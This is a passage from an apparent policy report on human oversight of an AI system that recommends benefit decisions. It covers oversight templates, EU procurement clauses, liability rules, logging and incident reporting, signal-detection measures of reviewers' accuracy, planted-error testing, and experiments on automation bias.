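| Task | Goals, risks, measurable results | Decide claims correctly and promptly; the main risk is refusing someone who is entitled |
| AI system | Inputs, outputs, autonomy, known weaknesses | Reads medical letters, summarises them and recommends "grant" or "refuse"; can leave out symptoms that vary |
| People | Skills, discretion, responsibilities, intentions | A clinician checks the summary; an official decides and may depart from the recommendation |
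| Organisation | Reporting lines, rules, resources | The official reports to a manager who sets daily targets |
| Oversight task | Purpose, and how the oversight itself could fail | Stop wrong refusals before they go out; official and clinician may each rely on the other |
| Oversight technology | Tools, signals, and how the tools could fail | The screen shows the letter beside the summary and highlights omitted passages, but may miss some |
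| Oversight personnel | Competence, authority, responsibility, intentions | The official, trained in fluctuating conditions, free to grant against the recommendation, with no bonus for speed |
| Oversight organisation | Teams, reporting, constraints | Omissions go to the vendor through the manager; 6,100 proposed refusals at 25 minutes each take about 2,540 hours |
| Monitor | Signals and frequency | The whole letter, for every proposed refusal |
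| Assess risk | How the overseer judges the danger | Could the omitted evidence change the result? |
| Decide | Rules and documentation | Grant if the letter supports it, ask the clinician if it is unclear, and record the reason |
| Intervene | Type and timing | Override before the decision goes out; ask the manager to suspend the system if omissions recur |

The entry for "oversight organisation" shows that a reviewer with 800 hours a year could read fewer than a third of the proposed refusals, so the agency would need just over three such reviewers or a different process. The personnel field on the compliance oversight form would still be empty, since nobody enforces the vendor's contract.

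Evidence that the template works comes from its designers. Teams of co-authors completed it for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and reading head scans. They found that it clarified who was responsible and exposed dependencies they might have overlooked. They also found that good answers required knowledge of the daily work, the technology and the rules, all of which one person seldom has.

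In the hiring case, an AI system scores applicants' recorded interviews from 0 to 100, and poor sound or a foreign accent can lower the score. The team wanted clearer roles for the two designated overseers, a technician and a compliance officer. Either can stop the scoring, but the completed form sets no threshold and leaves the timing to their discretion, so responsibility could become unclear and each could reasonably wait for the other. The air traffic team identified a similar risk between controllers and their supervisors. In the insulin case, the main overseer is the patient, who may be asleep while the system adjusts the dose.

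The teams completed the form unevenly, and the insulin team left out compliance oversight. Gaube and colleagues kept these differences to show that the template is flexible. In a contract, that flexibility is a drawback because a vendor could skip fields it would rather not answer. The agency should specify which fields are compulsory and have two people complete the form independently to see whether they describe the same arrangement.

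Naming people also achieves little if they lack time and information. The EU's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose AI models has developers assign four responsibilities (risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and give the people who hold them adequate resources. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) focuses on this allocation because it needs the most clarification. The code separates oversight from monitoring, but Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as part of oversight, so a vendor that follows both could give one employee conflicting job descriptions.

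### What the EU's model clauses leave blank

Public bodies in the EU can attach the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) to their main purchase contract. The clauses are not binding, as Inside Privacy's *EU’s Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* notes, and a lighter version exists for other AI systems. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells expected most purchases to fall under the light version, but he was writing before the EU had settled the AI Act. The Act classes systems that assess eligibility for benefits as high-risk, so an agency buying one should use the full version.

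The oversight clause follows Article 14 of the AI Act almost word for word. An optional annex has space for specific measures, but the buyer has to write them. No clause requires the buyer to appoint an overseer or give that person time to read. The Act will separately impose some of those duties on the buyer, but neglecting them would not breach these clauses.

The clauses do not define "defect", which appears in the clause on audits. If an audit finds that the vendor has not met its obligations, the vendor must remedy the "defects" within a reasonable period set by the agency or be in default. In context, the word seems to mean any failure to comply with the contract, so a summary that omitted a claimant's bad weeks would be a defect only if the contract covered such omissions. The annex on accuracy, where the agency could prohibit them, is also blank. The agency might still be able to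 rely on the sales brochure, because the clauses count promotional statements as evidence of the system's intended purpose.

The vendor also promises to cover third-party claims about intellectual property, data protection or equivalent rights that arise from using its system, and the agency promises to cover similar claims about the data it supplies. Neither promise clearly covers a wrong recommendation, so if the agency wants the vendor to contribute to tribunal costs, it must negotiate that in the main contract.

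The agency could fill the blanks with duties like these:

| Term | Who must do what | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Override | The vendor lets officials disregard, override and reverse any output without its help | Officials try all three on 20 test claims before accepting delivery |
| Defect | The vendor's summaries omit varying symptoms from no more than 2% of the letters that describe them | Each quarter, the agency tests 500 such letters that the vendor has not seen |
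| Oversight | The agency has a named official read the whole letter before each refusal | An auditor examines 50 decision logs a month |

Even the second duty needs a rule that allows for chance. In a test of 500 letters, a system whose true omission rate was exactly 2% would omit symptoms from more than ten letters, and so exceed 2%, in about two tests out of five. If the contract counted only more than 15 omissions as a defect, that system would fail about one test in twenty, but a system with a true rate of 3% would pass more than half the time. A larger test would distinguish the two systems better, and the contract should specify who pays for it.

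### Who can pass the loss to whom

A vendor with more bargaining power may refuse such terms. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that large technology companies have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems. Those organisations often have less power and money, and are not in the best position to spot risks. The committee also says in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that the relevant UK laws apply mainly at the point of deployment. It wants everyone in the supply chain to carry out due diligence, with duties that depend on their role and the gravity of the risk. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee considers the AI Act a possible starting point for defining those duties.

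The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, had taken the more reassuring view in July that existing law can largely deal with harm from AI without a special liability regime (SCL, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, 2026). A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the taskforce expects contracts to be the main way of allocating liability, with negligence filling the gaps.

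Both views can be right, because the taskforce examined whether the law offers remedies, while the committee was concerned with who has the power to negotiate them. Leaving liability to contracts works better for a government department that can walk away from a deal than for a small agency buying a standard product. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, also lists liability and redress among ten gaps in the UK's approach to AI. The tribunal can replace the agency's refusal regardless of the contract, which only affects whether the agency recovers any of the cost.

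### "Defect" in the new Product Liability Directive

In the EU, an injured person can sometimes sue the vendor without relying on a contract. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to put the new Product Liability Directive into national law. The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date, so a system already in use by then stays under the 1985 rules.

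The Council of the European Union's pre-publication text expressly includes software among products. A product is defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, including the instructions, foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and any effect of the product's ability to keep learning after sale. Meeting the vendor's own specification is therefore not a complete defence. A vendor that controls updates can also be liable for a defect introduced by an update, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

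The directive would still be of little use to most people whom the agency wrongly refused. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data not used professionally, but not months without a benefit. If the refusal caused a claimant diagnosed depression, she could claim for the illness and the resulting losses. She would have to show that the system was defective, and the vendor could argue that nobody expects "safety" from software that summarises letters.

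Its rules on evidence are more generous to claimants. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product is defective if the vendor refuses. The court must also presume a defect, or its link to the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The vendor can rebut these presumptions. Subpostmasters started from almost the opposite position, because English courts presumed that computers worked properly.

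The agency itself is outside these rules unless it develops the system or substantially modifies it. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to prove claims that someone used AI carelessly, but withdrew it in 2025. Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers disagree about bringing such rules back.

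### What to record when the official decides

A&O Shearman expect disputes about AI to depend heavily on evidence and causation, which makes record-keeping a practical safeguard. For the claimant with multiple sclerosis, a useful log might look like this:

| What to record | Example | Why nobody can recover it later |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer saw, and in what order | Summary from version 3.2 and "refuse" shown first; consultant's letter not opened | The vendor updates the system, and the new version may summarise the same letter differently |
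| Time spent | 70 seconds | People remember how they usually work, not how long one file took |
| Change made | None | The final decision alone does not show whether the official reversed an earlier choice |
| Reason given | "Agree with recommendation" | After an appeal, a reason may be a defence of the decision rather than the cause of it |

Six months after deciding a claim, an official who handles 45 a day will have dealt with nearly 5,000 others. Even an honest official could then reread the letter, notice the bad weeks and wrongly assume they had considered them at the time. The log should keep a copy of the original summary, because running the system again might produce a better one.

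Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, Article 12 will require vendors to build systems that automatically record events throughout the system's life. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after sale and track how it operates. Under Articles 19 and 26, vendors and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The Act specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the period of use, the database searched, the data that produced a match, and the people who verified it. A benefits system could probably comply by logging times and outputs without recording what the official read.

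Six months may also be too short. If the agency refused a claim in January and the tribunal heard the appeal in September, the log could lawfully have been deleted in July. The model clauses are better because they require the vendor to keep the logs it controls for the whole contract and then hand them over. But access during the contract is optional, and an agency without it would have to ask the vendor for evidence when the two might be in dispute. The agency should therefore insist on access, and on keeping each log until any appeal or compensation claim has ended.

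The template trials show what fuller records can contain. Air traffic systems log every action controllers take and their conversations with pilots. Gaube and colleagues suggest also storing intermediate calculations so that experts can trace a bad prediction. The insulin team warns that logs can miss exercise or illness. The agency's log would also miss a phone call between the official and the clinician unless someone noted it.

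At 30 seconds each, writing reasons for 10,000 decisions would take 83 hours, and the reviewer could read 200 files in that time. The logged timings can mislead, because a letter may stay open on the screen while the official is away from the desk. If managers used the timings to set targets, officials would soon learn to leave letters open. The agency should use the log to investigate decisions and test its oversight, and tell staff that it will not use the log to rank them by speed.

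### One refused claim under three reporting schemes

A log helps only if someone reads it, and an incident report can prompt someone to do so. In 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defined an "AI incident" as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harms include injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD defined an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

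The AI Act defines a "serious incident" more narrowly, as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The EU's medical device rules have their own definition of the term, which covers death, serious deterioration in health and serious threats to public health. It includes problems that might have led to these outcomes, and errors caused by the design of a screen.

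Suppose the agency is in an EU country in 2028, when the AI Act's high-risk rules will apply. Without the benefit, the claimant could not pay her carer, and she fell and was seriously injured. At the tribunal on 1 March, the agency learns of both the omitted bad weeks and the injury.

| Scheme | Does her case count? | Who must report, and to whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD definitions | Yes, as an incident, if the system's use indirectly led to the injury | Nobody; the definitions impose no duty | No deadline |
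| AI Act | Yes, if a link between the system and the injury is at least reasonably likely | The agency tells the vendor first, then the market surveillance authority; the vendor reports to the same authority | The agency immediately; the vendor as soon as it establishes the likely link, and by 16 March at the latest |
| EU medical device rules | No, because a system that decides who receives money is not a medical device | Nobody | No deadline |

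The vendor's 15 days can start when the agency becomes aware of the incident. If the agency takes ten days to tell the vendor, the vendor could have only five left. The limit is ten days if the person dies.

If the claimant had lost only money, the AI Act would require a report only if the refusal breached EU law that protects fundamental rights. An unlawful automated decision under the GDPR might qualify, but a mistake in applying a national benefits law would not automatically qualify. Eviction does not clearly fit any of the Act's categories. If a reviewer had noticed the omission and granted the claim, the omission would have counted as a hazard under the OECD's definitions but not as a serious incident under the Act.

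The answers change if a hospital uses similar software as a medical device to choose treatment. The manufacturer must normally report a serious incident to the national device authority within 15 days. This includes a mistake that a doctor caught in time, if it might have led to serious harm. In the United States, the hospital itself must also tell the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days if a device may have contributed to a patient's death. A British benefits agency has no comparable general duty for AI, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists mandatory incident reporting among the gaps.

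Vendors already face much tighter deadlines for security problems. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of digital products to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are exploiting. These duties began on 11 September, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) lists the deadlines: an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix for a vulnerability or within a month for a severe incident. If the benefits software were covered and a hacker used a flaw in it to read medical letters, the vendor would have to send a warning by the next day. But if the system left the bad weeks out of 100 letters, the vendor might not have to report it until somebody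 was seriously harmed.

The agency can close some of that gap by contract. It could define a reportable event as any confirmed recommendation to refuse an entitled claimant, whether or not a reviewer caught it, and require each side to notify the other within two working days. The vendor would then have 14 days to explain the cause as far as it could. Meanwhile the agency would search its logs for similar omissions and reopen any refusals that relied on them, without waiting for those claimants to appeal.

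## Measuring whether the named overseer catches errors

The agency's log can show that a named official opened the consultant's letter, spent six minutes on it and gave a reason, but the official may still have missed the bad weeks. To find out whether oversight works, the agency has to compare what its reviewers did with what they should have done. The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change, is the easiest figure to collect but is almost useless on its own.

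A manager cannot tell from the override rate alone whether reviewers are catching errors. The agency's reviewers override 220 of 10,000 recommendations, or 2.2%, and 700 of the 10,000 are wrong. If all 220 had been wrong, the overrides would have reduced the number of wrong decisions to 480. If the reviewers had picked recommendations at random, only about 15 of the 220 would have been wrong, and overriding the other 205 would have raised the total to about 890. The reviewers actually correct 180 errors and introduce 40, which leaves 560 wrong decisions.

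### Ability and readiness to intervene

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well a person can tell two things apart and how much evidence they want before they act. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs.

The calculation starts with two shares. The hit rate (H) is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer corrects, here 180 of 700, or 26%. The false alarm rate (F) is the share of right outputs that the overseer wrongly changes, here 40 of 9,300, or 0.4%. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formulas for ability, written d′ ("d-prime"), and for readiness to intervene, called the criterion (c):

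d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 16% becomes about −1, and 2.3% about −2. The reviewers' hit rate becomes −0.65 and their false alarm rate −2.63, so d′ is about 2.0 and the criterion about 1.6.

A d′ of 0 would mean the reviewers intervened no more often on wrong recommendations than on right ones. Someone with a d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion of 0 would correct 84% of the wrong recommendations and spoil 16% of the right ones. The agency's reviewers can tell right recommendations from wrong ones about as well, but their criterion of 1.6 means they need a lot of evidence before they intervene, so they seldom do.

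These reviewers miss three-quarters of the wrong recommendations, but their work still reduces wrong decisions by 20%. The EDPS calls oversight effective if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, a test they would arguably pass. An agency that reports "effective oversight" should also publish its reviewers' hit rate, the share of wrong recommendations they catch.

### What would help these reviewers

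Encouraging the reviewers to intervene more often should help them catch more errors, but they would also overturn more correct recommendations. Correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by about 13 to 1, so even a small rise in the false alarm rate would lead to wrong decisions on many claims. The table shows what the standard model predicts if either figure changes.

| Reviewers | Wrong recommendations corrected | Right recommendations spoiled | Wrong decisions left |
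|---|---|---|---|
| As now (d′ 2.0, criterion 1.6) | 180 | 40 | 560 |
| Somewhat readier (criterion 1.3) | 260 | 100 | 540 |
| Much readier (criterion 0.5) | 480 | 640 | 860 |
| Better at telling them apart (d′ 3.0, criterion 1.6) | 310 | 10 | 400 |

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out how the best criterion depends on how common wrong outputs are, how well the overseer can recognise them, and how bad each kind of mistake is. If both kinds are equally bad, the best criterion for the agency's reviewers is about 1.3, which would cut wrong decisions by 23% instead of 20%. A criterion of 0.5 would make sense only if missing a wrong recommendation were about five times as bad as spoiling a right one. The agency would therefore gain little from encouragement alone and much more from raising d′, which it can do by showing the letter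 beside the summary, marking omitted passages and allowing time to read.

Reviewers could also intervene less drastically, by sending a doubtful claim to a colleague for a full reading instead of overriding the recommendation. At a criterion of 0.5 they would refer about 1,120 claims, which would take roughly 470 hours at 25 minutes each. If the full readings were always correct, only 220 wrong decisions would remain. Real colleagues would make some mistakes, but spending 25 minutes on a mistaken referral is less harmful than a mistaken override, which can deprive someone of their benefit.

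The agency should also split the figures by type of recommendation. The reviewers correct 120 of the 400 wrongful refusals but only 60 of the 300 wrongful grants. All 40 of the correct recommendations they overturn are grants, so they are always right when they overturn a refusal but wrong two times in five when they overturn a grant. It would be sensible to encourage them to question refusals and to require a second reading before they overturn a grant.

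A high criterion can result from unread files as well as from timid reviewers. Suppose the reviewers read only 30% of the files, chosen at random, and sign the rest unread. If all 180 corrections and 40 spoiled claims come from the files they read, they catch 86% of the wrong recommendations in those files, with a d′ of about 3.3 and a criterion of about 0.6. The agency's totals would be the same, but these reviewers would need more time rather than encouragement. The agency can check for this in the log, which records which letters the reviewers opened.

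### Planting errors when nobody knows the truth

In practice the agency doesn't know that 700 recommendations are wrong. It can have someone check all 220 overrides, which takes about 92 hours and shows that 180 were right and 40 were mistaken. But this check doesn't show how many wrong recommendations the reviewers missed.

An organisation can estimate how often the named overseer catches errors by planting some. Staff take closed claims whose correct outcome an expert panel has settled, and remove a passage from each summary so that the recommendation becomes wrong. They put 100 of these claims into the ordinary queue under invented names, and intercept the decisions before any letter goes out. Airport security services do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

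If reviewers catch 26 of the 100, their hit rate is about 26%. The 180 real corrections would then be about 26% of all wrong recommendations, so the total would be about 690. With a sample of 100, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 35%, which puts the total between about 510 and 980. Finding 100 natural errors instead would mean reading about 1,430 files, which would take nearly 600 hours.

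The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the natural ones. If the staff plant obvious errors and reviewers catch 60% of them, the agency will conclude that the system made only 300 wrong recommendations. It is safest to copy omissions that reviewers or tribunals have already found in real claims, though these may be easier to spot than the ones nobody has noticed. The planted errors should also be few, because people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, so planting many could raise the catch rate. Adding 100 to a year's 10,000 claims raises the share of wrong recommendations only from 7% to about 8%, which leaves the reviewers' work much the same.

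Regulators could ask for such tests. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and experiments with real overseers, which take a lot of resources. A checklist could confirm that every reviewer had training and a working override button, but the agency's reviewers might have both and still catch only 26% of the errors.

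### Clinicians and caseworkers who received wrong advice

Researchers have planted errors in several recent experiments. In a trial from June to August 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that their diagnostic scores averaged 73%, against 85% for the doctors with error-free recommendations. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT.

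The trial had no group without AI, so the 14 points combine two effects. Some doctors may have followed bad advice against their own judgement, and others may have lacked the help that the comparison group got. Errors in half the cases are also far more than a hospital would tolerate.

An experiment with American caseworkers separates the two effects. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 people from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help clients apply for benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food stamps. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had written the wrong suggestions in advance, so the chatbot was right between 53% and 100% of the time.

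On average, the suggestions raised caseworkers' accuracy from 49% to 70%. But on the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, accuracy was 38% without a suggestion, 73% with a correct one, and about 19% with a wrong one. On easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by roughly two-thirds, so caseworkers got questions wrong that they would probably have answered correctly on their own.

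Caseworkers could hardly tell a good chatbot from a bad one. Their estimates of a chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04), and they agreed with good and bad chatbots about equally often. They also rejected a lot of good advice, getting only 65% of the hard questions right even when every suggestion was correct. Years of experience made little difference.

If the agency's reviewers performed like the caseworkers in the experiment, they would correct about 130 of the 700 wrong recommendations and change about 2,500 of the right ones to wrong ones. That comparison is too harsh, because Gosciak and colleagues chose hard questions, and more than a third of the caseworkers failed an attention check. The caseworkers also advise clients and do not decide claims. The experiment still shows why the false alarm rate matters, since an agency that counted only missed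 errors would overlook the larger number of right recommendations that its reviewers made wrong.

Expertise seems to help in some settings. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes the experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggested ratings. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. In a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical AI system from Google, general cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that cardiologists usually identified such fabrications, and that cardiologist and system together made fewer errors overall. The 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it excludes any fabrications they missed.

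### Judges and child-protection supervisors

Judges who set bail in parts of the United States see a risk score and can depart from it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied real bail decisions rather than a randomised experiment. They had to account for missing evidence, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The benefits agency has a similar problem, since it rarely learns whether someone it refused was entitled to benefits unless they appeal.

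Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges made overrides no better than random. In signal detection terms, their d′ is near zero when they depart from the score, so encouraging them to override more often would not help, however conscientious they are. The other 10% did at least as well as the algorithm, so a court could benefit from learning what they do differently. A definition of oversight that required only authority and independence would not distinguish between the two groups.

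A recent field experiment is more encouraging about officials who work with risk scores. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors received the usual case records for every referral and an algorithmic risk score for only some. The score led them to arrange more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the rest. There were also fewer later reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

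This experiment tested whether the score improved the supervisors' decisions, not whether the supervisors caught the score's mistakes. Its main strength is that it measured what happened to the children afterwards. The agency could likewise follow up the people it refused, instead of waiting for appeals.

### How the screen and the job affect the overseer

The design of the screen can change how much evidence people want without changing how often they are right. Benk and Miller asked 290 people in an online experiment whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, and others had a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to decide that the theme was present. Their decision criterion was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people working alone.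 People who could explore the evidence without seeing a recommendation had about the same criterion as people working alone.

A "hit" in this experiment meant finding a theme, not correcting the AI, so the figures do not translate directly into override rates. The participants were members of the public doing word puzzles. Those who knew more about the puzzles were better at telling the answers apart, but their threshold moved just as much. The risk for the agency is that an official who sees "refuse" on the screen will accept weaker evidence for a refusal. Hiding the recommendation until the official has formed a view might prevent this, but it would take longer. People who explored the evidence took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who received only a recommendation.

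Attention also depends on whether the work is tolerable over months. In a three-month study of interface design by Faas and colleagues, the tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations called the task "boring", "tedious" and "like a chore". After eight weeks the researchers added five features that let tutors filter conversations, save them for later, share them with each other, message students and receive comments on their own feedback.

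The tutors most valued the sharing feature and the filter, which let them choose more interesting conversations. In questionnaires, all but one reported a greater sense of mastery than before the changes. But a filter can distort oversight if people use it to avoid dull cases, and the claimant's letter might have looked dull because its diagnosis was ordinary and its summary was tidy. The study did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught, so it cannot show whether the changes improved their accuracy.

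The tutors gave contradictory feedback and noticed it themselves. One realised they had treated something as a problem in one chat and as its opposite in another. The tutors asked for common guidance, but Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface could have supplied it, because someone first had to decide how the assistant should behave. Until that was decided, nobody could have calculated a hit rate for these tutors. The agency, by contrast, can plant an omitted symptom, but only because it has already decided that omitting one is an error.

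### Whether a description changes conduct

Few experiments have varied the description of the overseer's role or responsibility and then counted the errors the overseer caught. The closest evidence comes from experiments that varied the description of the AI instead.

Emma Wiles of Boston University led an experiment with about 1,260 managers in human resources and finance. Each had 20 minutes to review five documents containing planted errors. According to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, the documents differed only in their stated author, which was an AI tool for some managers, an AI employee called ALEX-3 for others, and a human employee for the rest.

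SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026) reports that labelling AI an "AI employee" rather than an "AI tool" made little difference in the full sample, but mattered among the roughly 23% of surveyed managers whose companies already put AI agents on their organisation charts. *Adding AI to the org chart*, from the MIT research centre IDE, reports that these managers monitored the "AI employee" 16% less intensively than the "AI tool", relied more on other people's reviews, and shifted accountability from themselves to the AI. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary by some of the researchers' collaborators, reports that the accountability these managers assigned to individuals fell by 9 percentage points and the share they assigned to the AI rose by 8.

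This is the best available evidence that a word can change how carefully someone checks, but it is fragile. The researchers counted 813 responses as reliable, and 23% of those would be fewer than 190 people, or about 60 for each label. Companies that put AI on their organisation charts probably differ from others in many ways, so the label may matter only where daily practice already supports it. A plausible lesson for the agency is to avoid giving software job titles. A form marked "assessed by Alex" could undo some of the benefit of naming a human official.

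The same experiment supports keeping any penalty for referrals small. In the control group, 98% of managers asked for a further review when it was free, but only 45% did when it carried a cost. An agency that counted each full reading against an official's daily target would be penalizing the official for doing one.

Labels also affected how teachers corrected scores. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), education experts received identical student work with a deliberately inaccurate score, attributed to either a person or an AI. More than 1,300 teachers took part, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. When the score was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks stayed 22% further from the objective rating if they thought an AI had given it. The label made no such difference when the score was too generous. If benefits officials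 behave similarly, they will be slowest to correct the system when it wrongly recommends refusal, which is when claimants most need the correction.

Making people feel more responsible has less predictable effects. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), participants received AI advice while judging whether hotel reviews were genuine. Higher stakes sometimes improved their use of the advice and sometimes worsened it, depending partly on the kind of explanation they saw. A registered experiment on forecasting product demand, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, varies people's accountability for an AI's errors, but it runs until December 2027 and has no results yet.

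Quick feedback may help overseers catch more errors than a stricter job description would. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes an experiment in which 450 people solved puzzles with an AI assistant. Half earned a small bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the assistant's faulty advice, compared with 20% among the others. The researchers changed the bonus and the feedback together, so either could explain the difference. The agency could give officials similar feedback on part of their ordinary work by planting faulty claims and telling them as soon as they sign one.

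None of these experiments gave officials two different definitions of oversight and compared their hit rates, but the agency could. Half its officials, chosen at random, would keep the form on which they "approve the decision". The others would get a form that makes them responsible for comparing the whole letter with the summary. Both groups should receive the same planted errors and the same amount of time. Otherwise, the agency could not tell whether the wording or the extra time made the difference. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 26% to 40%, the agency would need about 180 planted errors in each group, and more if a few careful officials account for most of the catches.

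### When catching errors is not the aim

Some people want a human to oversee decisions for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price identify eight roles that a human in the loop may have, according to a summary by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme. One is correcting errors, while others concern the legitimacy of the decision and the dignity of the person it affects. A claimant might reasonably want someone to consider her circumstances even if a machine would decide just as accurately. An official could do that without correcting a single recommendation, so catching few errors would be a poor reason to abolish the role.

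*Don't blame me* (2026) describes a dilemma in which restricting what overseers can do makes a system safer but weakens their moral responsibility, which is one reason for having overseers. Suppose the agency's software blocked every refusal when a letter mentioned fluctuating symptoms. Wrongful refusals would fall, but the official would have less to decide. The agency should then credit those corrections to the software and measure the official's hit rate on the remaining claims.

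If the aim is legitimacy or dignity, the agency can record how many claimants spoke, before the decision, to someone with the power to change it. It can ask someone who took no part in the decision whether the refusal letter addresses the evidence the claimant relied on. It can also ask claimants whether anyone listened to them, and report the answers of successful and unsuccessful claimants separately, because people who receive the money are likely to judge the process more kindly.

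An agency could improve its scores on these measures by training officials to sound attentive, without getting them to read any more letters. Planted claims offer a partial check. If an official writes "I considered all the medical evidence" on a claim whose letter plainly contradicts the summary, the agency can check the official's stated reasons as well as their accuracy.

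## Whether common definitions have changed who answers for harm

An official who catches more of the system's mistakes protects future claimants, but a claimant the agency has already wrongly refused needs a person or organisation to correct the decision and answer for it. A definition can help with that only if it creates a duty, the duty changes what people do, their conduct leaves a record that outsiders can check, and the record leads to a correction or a sanction.

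At the benefits agency, the contract's limit on omitted symptoms would create the duty, and the vendor might retrain its system to meet it. The quarterly test would provide the record, and the agency could demand repairs or withhold payment if the system failed. But if the contract let the vendor decide which letters "describe varying symptoms", the vendor could leave out the difficult ones, and the claimant with multiple sclerosis might get no help even if every later step worked as intended.

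Institutions can also face consequences without a common definition. A public inquiry and a series of court cases exposed Robodebt and the Horizon convictions, although the professions involved had never agreed on what "delegation" or "error" meant. If a law defines a term and a fine follows some years later, the sequence is therefore weak evidence that the definition caused the fine.

### Uber's automatic deactivations

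In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over software that deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board published the authority's account of the case as *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The software temporarily deactivated drivers whom it flagged for suspected fraud or whose customer reviews were too low, and permanently deactivated those whose reviews stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were inactive. The authority found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about how it made them.

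The case began when 171 French drivers complained to the French regulator, CNIL, through a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. It passed to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

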